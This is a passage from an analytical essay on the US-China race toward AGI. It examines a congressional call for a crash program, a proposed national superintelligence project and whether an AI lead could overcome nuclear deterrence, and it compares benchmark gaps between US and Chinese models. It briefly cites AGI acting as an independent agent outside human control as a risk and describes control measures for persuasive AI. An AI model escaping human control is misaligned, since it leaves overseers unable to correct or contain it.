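The report's findings on AI describe rapid Chinese progress, large investments and military projects such as unmanned weapons, though they also put the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. The findings are good evidence that China wants to be strong in AI, which hardly anyone disputes. The claim that China is racing to build AGI is much more specific, because a country could invest heavily in factory robots, surveillance and drones without trying to build a system that matches people at everything.

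Lovely also found basic mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called the company OpenAI a "closed model". These mistakes matter less than the missing evidence, since the commissioners could still be right about China despite them. The report's definition of AGI is a bigger problem. It doesn't clearly distinguish AGI from superintelligence, so Congress could not use it to tell when the program had succeeded.

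Lovely cited a 2017 national plan whose targets looked like ordinary industrial growth, but he did not claim to have shown that China wasn't racing. A public document that old is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in late 2024.

The commissioners may have had evidence they could not publish, since they received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex. Helberg did not reply when Lovely asked him for comment. But Kuiken's account suggests that the recommendation came more from caution than from secret intelligence. He told his colleagues to expect to be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them that it had moved further ahead than they thought.

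That attitude is sensible for anyone preparing for a disaster, but it is too broad a reason for a crash program, because it would justify one whatever China was doing. It also leaves out the possibility that the American program would start the race it was meant to win. Lovely compared the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. New intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had dozens, but the scare had already helped to justify a large military build-up.

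The commissioners could have first asked for better information about whether China was trying to build AGI, but none of their ten key recommendations does so. The tenth would give the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to assess a different question, how well American agencies could detect Chinese preparations for war.

### What a national project would need

The commission left the design of the program to others, and Harris and Harris (2025) tried to work it out in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and researchers at the leading laboratories. Most of the people they quote are anonymous, and they blacked out long passages for security reasons, so readers cannot check much of what the report says.

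Harris and Harris toured a data centre worth about $2 billion with former special forces operators, one of whom described an attack costing around $20,000 that would destroy a key component. The site's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. Harris and Harris say that simple add-ons would stop the cheapest versions of this attack, but other weaknesses would take years to fix. For instance, most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts, and one Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the small controller chips that monitor servers and keep running when the servers are off. Several teams had looked into upgrading existing data centres to the necessary standard and tentatively concluded that it could not be done. The project would therefore need new ones, preferably far from cities.

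The United States could not hide the project either. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that its energy use would reveal it, and dividing it among several sites would expose the communication links between them. They expect China to learn of the project at the start, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort.

Harris and Harris respond that the United States should disrupt and delay China's projects while it secures its own. They argue that no national superintelligence project could work without offensive operations from the first day. Aschenbrenner had focused on guarding American data centres. Harris and Harris admit that their approach could cause escalation, but think that building superintelligence would probably provoke retaliation anyway. If they are right, a crash program would mean a campaign of sabotage against a nuclear power, which is much more than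 the commission asked Congress to approve.

Harris and Harris give more thought to control than the commission did. Under their plan, the leaders responsible for strategy, security and AI control would each have to approve dangerous training runs. A technical expert with authority over the whole project would watch for signs that control was being lost, and researchers could take concerns directly to the people overseeing it. Once an AI became persuasive enough, no one would be allowed to use it alone. Harris and Harris also want better intelligence on China, partly because it might let the United States choose not to build superintelligence at all if nobody could control it. This is an important reservation because it means the project would not aim only to win.

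They think the Department of Energy would probably have to own the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear materials. But most of the specialists they spoke to, including people inside the government, doubted that it could run such a project day to day. The government would supervise and keep a close watch on security, control and the chain of command, while the companies did most of the building.

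Cost is another reason for this design. The biggest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, an amount equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. A national project would cost significantly more than that each year. Harris and Harris therefore want private investors to keep paying for better AI and to receive the profits from any models that are safe to sell, while the government pays for the security and oversight that investors won't fund. Someone would then have to decide which models were safe to sell, and investors' profits would depend on that decision.

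They also offer more evidence about China than the commission did, though it is still thin. They describe reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made some employees hand in their passports. They point to a Chinese announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI infrastructure, worth about $137 billion at market exchange rates, or $275 billion adjusted for lower Chinese prices. They think the announcement could be the first decisive move in a national superintelligence strategy. But their source for the figure is the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, and a bank can finance an industry without any such strategy.

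### What Washington did next

By early December 2026 Congress had not set up the commission's program, and the leading American laboratories were still separate, competing companies. A secret merger is unlikely if Harris and Harris are right that nobody could hide the power supply it would need.

The Trump administration described AI as a race but left most of the development to companies. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition "Manhattan Project 2", according to Gibbons. That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which did not include a national AGI laboratory. The House Republican Policy Committee said the plan aimed to speed up innovation, build infrastructure in the United States and lead in international AI diplomacy and security.

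On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to help scientists use AI in their research. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), makes it sound like a crash program by calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The department is to combine its supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. Scientists will apply these to at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The order never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

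The spending is correspondingly modest. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects in July 2026. That is about 2 percent of what the big cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, nonetheless calls the mission the Manhattan Project of the AI era in its headline, which suggests that a grant program for scientists can look more threatening from abroad.

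The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, which adds to the confusion. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it, but the same website promotes "SI literacy" for schoolchildren. The administration expects the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" to set global standards, which is closer to Altman's idea of a lead than to Aschenbrenner's.

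On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI. They agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, all of which are voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the message to the companies was to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

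Aschenbrenner expected the laboratories to merge in a way that was "voluntary" in the same sense as their 2023 safety promises to the White House. In 2026 they made further promises but did not merge. He gave the merger until 2028, so his forecast could still prove right, but so far the government supervises the laboratories fairly lightly as competing companies.

### Testing the Manhattan Project comparison

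Kuiken is right that the Manhattan Project worked through contracts with industry. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built the reactors that made the project's plutonium. A modern program could likewise rely on private companies and still answer to the government.

In the 1940s the government was the only buyer of atomic bombs and paid for the whole project, which cost less than a tenth, in today's money, of what the cloud companies expected to spend in 2025. AI companies, by contrast, already have investors and many paying customers, and could earn a lot by refusing to join. A merged project would have to buy them out, compel them, or let them go on selling products based on the technology it was trying to keep secret.

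Gibbons raises this last difficulty, quoting two experts who say that nothing about nuclear weapons is comparable to the public release of a powerful AI model. AI companies make money by releasing their models, whereas the United States never had to give the public access to its bombs to fund the next one. Each AI release also gives rivals something to study or copy.

The goal was also clearer in 1945. The scientists wanted a bomb, and the test in New Mexico that July showed that they had one. AI improves by degrees, and people disagree about what would count as AGI, so the leaders of a crash program might never be able to say that the race was over.

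Secrecy also helped the Manhattan Project. Germany and Japan did not know enough about it to attack its factories or bargain over its result. From the start, Congress would debate an AI project's budget and satellites could photograph its power lines, so rivals would have years to respond.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project also shows a risk of racing an opponent whose progress is uncertain. Fear of a German bomb drove the project at first. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having one. The work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because the original reason for the project had gone, but almost no one else left for that reason.

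## Whether an AI lead would become military dominance

A successful crash program would produce a superintelligence in a data centre. Before its owner could dominate anyone, the AI would have to invent better weapons, factories would have to mass-produce them, and armed forces would have to learn to use them. The first of the six claims assumes that all this can happen before rivals catch up.

### From research to the battlefield

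In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a country that started with horses and trenches would have tank armies within a couple of years, and nuclear missiles and stealth aircraft a few years later. He also expects robots to take over factory work, which would speed up production as well as research.

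Each step can be delayed. An AI might simulate thousands of designs for a rocket motor, but engineers would still want to fire a real one, because the simulation might leave out the flaw that makes the motor explode. Factories need machine tools, explosives and skilled workers. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States took about three years to increase its production of artillery shells, a very old technology, from roughly 14,000 a month to 40,000.

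Procurement and training take time too. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. People would still have to set up the factories and settle a great many small questions on which parts of the government disagree. The armed forces would then face thousands more decisions before they could use the drones in a war.

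A superintelligence could do much of this planning, and autonomous weapons don't need trained crews, so the delays might be much shorter than they are today. But existing industry, which is slow, would have to build the first robot factories, and officials would have to decide how far to trust weapons that nobody had used in combat.

Cyberweapons could avoid most of these delays because they need hardly any manufacturing. Jim Mitre of RAND uses one as his example of a "wonder weapon" in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He describes a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not launch one in return. The victim could still fire its missiles unless the attack had also disabled them.

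A sudden wonder weapon is one of five problems that Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd think AGI might pose. AGI might also shift the balance of power more gradually as armed forces adopt it, help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, act as an independent agent outside human control, and make the world less stable as countries race to get it. Mitre and Predd offer these as possibilities to plan for, not predictions. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, also reports his warning that progress on one problem could worsen another. For instance, an American rush to build a wonder weapon might make the world less stable.

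On the gradual shift, Mitre points out that adopting a military technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it. Britain had the first true aircraft carrier in 1918, but by 1942 Japan and the United States were using carriers far more effectively. If AI follows this pattern, a lead in research would be worth less than Aschenbrenner thinks.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can decide a war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he credits with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as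 decisive.

Aschenbrenner's figures for the Gulf War are roughly right but omit some important facts. About half of the 292 coalition dead died in accidents or from other non-combat causes. The US Air Force's survey of the war suggests that around 20,000 Iraqi soldiers died, the bottom of his range. The 100-hour ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing, which destroyed many of the Iraqi tanks and drove many soldiers to desert. Postwar American estimates put perhaps 200,000 to 350,000 Iraqi soldiers in the area, against more than 500,000 Americans alone, whereas Aschenbrenner says the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers.

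Skill also explains part of the result. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's technology was so effective because the Iraqis made serious mistakes. Some of their best units sheltered tanks behind heaps of loose sand, which American shells went through, and posted no sentries to warn of an attack. In simulations of a major tank battle, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis had prepared properly or if the Americans lacked their thermal sights. Such a lopsided victory seems to have needed both the technology and the mistakes.

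Chinese forces might not repeat Iraq's mistakes in the Gulf War, but superintelligence could improve the democratic coalition's planning and tactics as well as its weapons, which would widen the gap in skill. The Gulf War is therefore decent evidence that a large lead can produce very one-sided victories in conventional battles. It is much weaker evidence for lasting dominance, since the US-led coalition stopped well short of Baghdad and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another 12 years.

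Fearon doubts that AI would even favour the attacker in conventional wars, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and aim would make them easier to hit. He accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize some territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but he thinks this would be nothing new in military history.

### Why a disarming strike would have to be nearly perfect

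Unlike Iraq in 1991, China and Russia have nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. If it can still do so after being hit by a nuclear attack, it has a second-strike capability.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons in a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy all the weapons in a surprise attack, cut the links between the rival's leaders and their weapons, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make this possible. He suggests that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, that millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces from inside the rival's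 country, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 99 percent of them, leaving three. A 300-kiloton warhead is about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and over the centre of a large city it could kill several hundred thousand people. Three could therefore kill more Americans in a day than the roughly 400,000 who died in the Second World War. China had at least 600 warheads by 2025, so the same success rate would leave it with at least six.

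The attacker could not be sure that only three warheads would survive. If each warhead independently had a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all 300 would be about 5 percent (0.99^300). To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98 percent per warhead. In practice the warheads' chances of survival would not be independent, because many of them share a submarine. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200.

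Missile defence could stop some of the warheads that survived the attack. If three survived and interceptors had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, the attacker would still have about a 27 percent chance of losing at least one city. It would have to accept this risk while relying on a plan it had never been able to rehearse in full.

Experts disagree about whether destroying only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal would be worthwhile. Most academic theorists think that even 10 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would do so much damage that destroying the other 90 percent would achieve little. US policy has long leaned towards the opposite view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A president who expected to lose only two might also make more believable threats. Winter-Levy points out that how much damage a country would accept is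 a political question, which better technology cannot settle. An elected government would probably accept very little, except perhaps in a war that had already begun.

### Submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, find every submarine on patrol, and track them all until its weapons arrived.

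Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could make this affordable. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he explains that a moving submarine can leave a faint wake on the surface, which radar satellites can sometimes detect at night or through cloud. Other satellites could use lasers to find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Either method would reveal a submarine only briefly, so he proposes using underwater drones to follow it.

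The submarine's owner could respond in many ways, such as jamming the sensors, playing recordings of a submarine from decoys, or keeping its fleet in home waters where it can attack the drones. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that China, Russia and the United States could put missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy navies. Clouds also cover roughly two-thirds of the ocean at any time, which limits the lasers.

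History offers some support to both sides. The US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. A rival's submarines can therefore become vulnerable for years before it adapts. But Winter-Levy says that even then the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

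Missiles carried on trucks are probably easier for AI to find. Russia and China drive theirs between tunnels, bridges and other hiding places, often at night or under cloud. The United States already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China has shown its launchers in public parades, so there are plenty of pictures for training an AI to recognise them. An attacker could bombard the whole area a truck was in, so the AI would not have to find its exact position, and the attacker would need far fewer warheads if the AI narrowed that area.

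Some very simple countermeasures could help a state hide its launchers, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or making the real ones drive faster. In a crisis, it might shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage. A weaker power does not need advanced AI for most of this. But it must always keep some of its launchers hidden, and a network of radar satellites would make that harder.

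### Missile defence and command systems

A national missile defence would have to detect a launch, track hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them within about half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The attacker can release decoys along with the warheads, and decoys usually cost less than interceptors. AI might get better at telling decoys from warheads, but it would have to learn from the other country's missile tests, which that country could deliberately make misleading.

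Aschenbrenner cites Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles. But more than half of the weapons Iran used were slow drones, and a 99 percent interception rate against 300 nuclear warheads would still let three through.

A perfect missile shield would also leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that may be able to travel thousands of miles to a coastal city. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, perhaps in shipments of illegal drugs, which governments have never managed to keep out. Doing so would be extremely dangerous for everyone, but a country that expected to lose its deterrent might try it.

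An attacker could also try to stop the order to fire, rather than find or intercept the weapons. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including early warning satellites, radars, aircraft and radio links. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Hacking therefore seems more promising than bombing. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, though also the most uncertain. Even Pimpale thinks outright hacking of launch-on-warning systems is unlikely, but he argues that AI could find flaws that let an attacker confuse or delay them.

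Fearon's answer is to disconnect the most important systems from outside networks and to protect radio messages with random codes kept on paper at both ends. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if its leadership had been killed. An attacker could not test its malware on the real systems without risking discovery, so it would have to guess whether a successful hack would prevent retaliation. A hack that delayed retaliation by an hour could still help, but only if the attacker could find and destroy the weapons in that time.

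### Whether defenders could keep up

These countermeasures take time, and the sceptics mostly assume that rivals will have enough of it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their nuclear forces, but that rapid AI-driven advances might not leave them time to do so. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. In that scenario, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines was first deployed, sensing technology would already be 50 years beyond the level expected when the submarine retired.

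Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast a threatened state can respond. If the advantage comes faster than the response, the state may be vulnerable for a while. They also distinguish between software and hardware. A rival would see thousands of new satellites or a fleet of underwater drones and could start responding before they were finished, but it might not notice that an AI had suddenly become much better at analysing intelligence the United States already had. However good its analysis, the United States probably doesn't collect enough data to track every submarine, so a breakthrough in software alone would threaten mobile missiles more than submarines.

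Pimpale argues that nuclear deterrence has survived because disarming a rival is too expensive, not because it is impossible. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so a rival can always afford to build more missiles than the leader can stop. If AI made interceptors cheap enough while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader could stop as many missiles as the rival could build.

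His numbers support a more modest conclusion than he draws. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would cut the interceptor's price from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's. His example instead assumes a hundredfold cut, to $100,000. Even a tenfold cut would be difficult. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The remaining savings would have to come from production.

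Pimpale gives reasons to expect some savings. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, because its price mostly reflects design and testing. Robots could cut production costs further. He is probably right that a rival could not rely on outspending the leader forever, but the rival could also use cheap decoys or delivery methods that interceptors cannot stop.

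### What nuclear weapons protect

Fearon argues more broadly that a country with far superior conventional forces might not prevail over a nuclear-armed one. Before nuclear weapons, he says, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger one could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction in which each bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side with more at stake may outbid a stronger opponent.

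North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer people than South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous. They have also helped it resist American pressure to give them up. Fearon concludes that an AI lead would give its owner only limited power over a nuclear rival, and that fear of China getting AGI first does not justify an intense arms race or preventive attacks. He worries more that AI would make propaganda more effective and help terrorists make biological weapons.

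Fearon's argument is more convincing about invasion than about other kinds of pressure. A state using AI might win many disputes that its rival did not think were worth risking nuclear war over, and together these wins could give it a great deal of influence. Fearon also admits he does not know whether one side could find every enemy hacker in its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications. If it could, conventional attacks would become much more effective, at least for a time.

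Leaders would also have to be willing to launch a disarming strike. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe this and be willing to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons because of it. Pimpale thinks greater precision could make this decision easier, because accurate low-yield weapons might reduce the expected death toll from millions to tens of thousands. That estimate assumes that the victim doesn't retaliate.

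The researcher Coates also concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not provide a decisive advantage, because the technical conditions for one are demanding. Patell and Guest, who cite Coates's then-unpublished manuscript in *Demonstrating Restraint*, agree that the conditions are demanding, since the AI's owner would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept.

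### Methods nobody has thought of

These objections all concern weapons and sensors that people can already imagine. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* concedes that undermining nuclear deterrence is "a high bar" but argues that a superintelligence might find several ways to do it. A superintelligence could presumably also find ways that no human would think of. Aschenbrenner mentions remotely deactivating every nuclear weapon but doesn't suggest how.

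Experts have failed to foresee such things before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Twelve years later the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. It would be foolish to rule out a comparable surprise from a superintelligence.

Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. Some limits would apply to any AI. It could not send signals faster than light, predict which route of attack a general will later choose by a private coin toss, or locate a submarine that no sensor had picked up. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist's stronger claim that combining the sensor data needed for a disarming strike is too complex for any computer. That claim may go too far,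 because problems that are intractable in general often have good approximate solutions in practice. AI's predictions of protein shapes are one example, though in a disarming strike even a very good approximation might miss one submarine.

Fearon also argues that if AI could do anything physics allows, including controlling people's minds, no country could safely trust its own leaders with it. The sensible response would then be to stop everyone from building it rather than to race. This is a serious problem for the coalition strategy, which needs AI powerful enough to overcome nuclear deterrence but still safe for an elected government to control.

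The possibility of unknown methods makes Fearon's conclusion less than certain and gives rivals a reason to be afraid. But a coalition could not plan around a method that nobody had found. If its AI did find one, the coalition would still have to build it and believe it would work the first time. Claim 1 therefore seems plausible for conventional war and much less likely against a large nuclear power, unless progress is so fast that the rival has almost no time to respond.

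### Economic growth as another route

The coalition might not need to threaten a war if it became rich enough. Aschenbrenner thinks robots and automated research could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, which would make the leader's economy far larger than any other within a decade. If that economy grew at 30 percent a year while an equally large rival grew at 3 percent, it would be about ten times bigger after a decade. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a similar path, in which a large AI lead brings economic, then industrial, and finally military superiority.

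A tenfold advantage might not be enough. According to Winter-Levy, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot make Russia give way on the issues it cares about most. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea and have not persuaded it to disarm. At the growth rates above, the leader would need about 30 years to build a thousandfold advantage.

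These comparisons show the limits of pressure, but a very rich coalition could also offer rewards. It could sell cheap medicines and energy to countries that accepted its rules, and draw a rival's trading partners away without threatening anyone. Nuclear weapons do little to stop this. This approach is closer to Amodei's plan than to Aschenbrenner's, because it wins over other countries one at a time.

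Growth might eventually help the coalition overcome nuclear deterrence too, by paying for the satellites, drones and interceptors that make a disarming strike so expensive today. But the rival would see the factories being built and could use the time to build more weapons and hide them better. Economic superiority would probably give the coalition enormous influence long before it could safely order a nuclear power to do anything its leaders saw as a threat to its survival.

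## How large the lead is and whether China is racing

How much time a rival would have to protect its nuclear forces depends partly on how far behind it starts. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to reach superintelligence about two years before China. In late 2026, the best Chinese models available to the public were roughly two to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on who measured the gap and which tests they used.

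### How researchers measure a lead

Researchers usually measure the lead with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. They take a Chinese model's score and find the first American model that did at least as well. The lag is the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

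By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. Such a lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so any single figure depends a lot on when it is measured. It also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot had sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October, and counting from that date would cut the initial lag to 52 days.

Other comparisons measure the gap in test scores. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Such percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on how hard the test is. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100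 percent. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

The American lead looks much larger in computing power, which is an earlier indicator because companies need chips before they can train models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. But Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, so the location of chips doesn't show who uses them.

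None of these measures covers models that companies have not released. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but released it only in April 2025, so measuring from the release misses about four months of its lead. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Unreleased models matter a great deal for the coalition strategy, because the AI that started an intelligence explosion would probably be used inside a laboratory before its release. Chinese companies can hold models back too, so the actual lead could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

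### Estimates of the gap in 2026

The longest record of the lead uses Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In data through the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Individual estimates are less precise than these averages suggest. The margin of error on DeepSeek-V3.2's score, for example, ran from about the level of an OpenAI model released ten months before it to about the level of an xAI model released five months before it. DeepSeek-V3.2 was released in December 2025.

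CAISI estimated in May 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five fields, including mathematics, software and hacking. On its scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

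DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks it reported, whereas CAISI committed to its set in advance and included tasks that were not public. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, its published results likewise had the model beating Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, as the commentator scaling01 (2026) recounts in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

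*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports this. It found that open models were about eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. A model may have been trained on public questions or close copies of them, so private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar work.

The gap also varies by subject. Hacking is one of the most relevant subjects for a coalition hoping to disable a rival's computers. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the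 best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. This gap may not last either, as The Next Web reported that month that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 81 percent on a hacking test on which Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent.

Some evidence suggests that the overall gap narrowed during 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on one widely used index. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that three leading American models scored 53 and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. But these figures come from different tests, and old benchmarks become too easy to distinguish the leading models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore compares each generation of models on tests from the same era.

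A 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the US lead at three to 12 months, according to a Chinese translation on Huxiu. Even 12 months is only half the lead Aschenbrenner wanted. His version of claim 2 holds only if the United States has a large hidden lead or widens its lead substantially in the next few years.

### What a lead means at the current pace

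Data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, can be used to convert a lead in months into a difference in capability. METR tests models on tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it. In November 2026 it reported that the length of task AI could complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached about 27 hours.

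If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a leader with a lead of L months has AI that can complete tasks 2^(L/3.6) times as long as its rival's can. The table applies this formula to a leader whose AI can complete 27-hour tasks.

| Lead | Leader's advantage | Length of task the rival's AI can complete |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | about 1.5 times | 18 hours |
| 6 months | about 3 times | 8.5 hours |
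| 8 months | almost 5 times | 6 hours |
| 24 months | about 100 times | 16 minutes |

With a two-month lead, both sides have AI that can do a couple of days of skilled work, though the rival's needs slightly more help. With a two-year lead, the leader's AI can carry out a small research project while the rival's can fix a bug. Aschenbrenner had roughly this difference in mind.

Constant doubling is a strong assumption. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025. Counting back 20 months from 27 hours at the current pace gives about 34 minutes, so progress over that period must have been a little slower on average, although METR also changed its tasks. An intelligence explosion could make progress much faster.

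The calculation also assumes that the rival follows the same path a fixed number of months later. But the leader could widen its lead if its AI speeds up its research, or the rival could catch up by copying the leader's work.

### Chips and electricity

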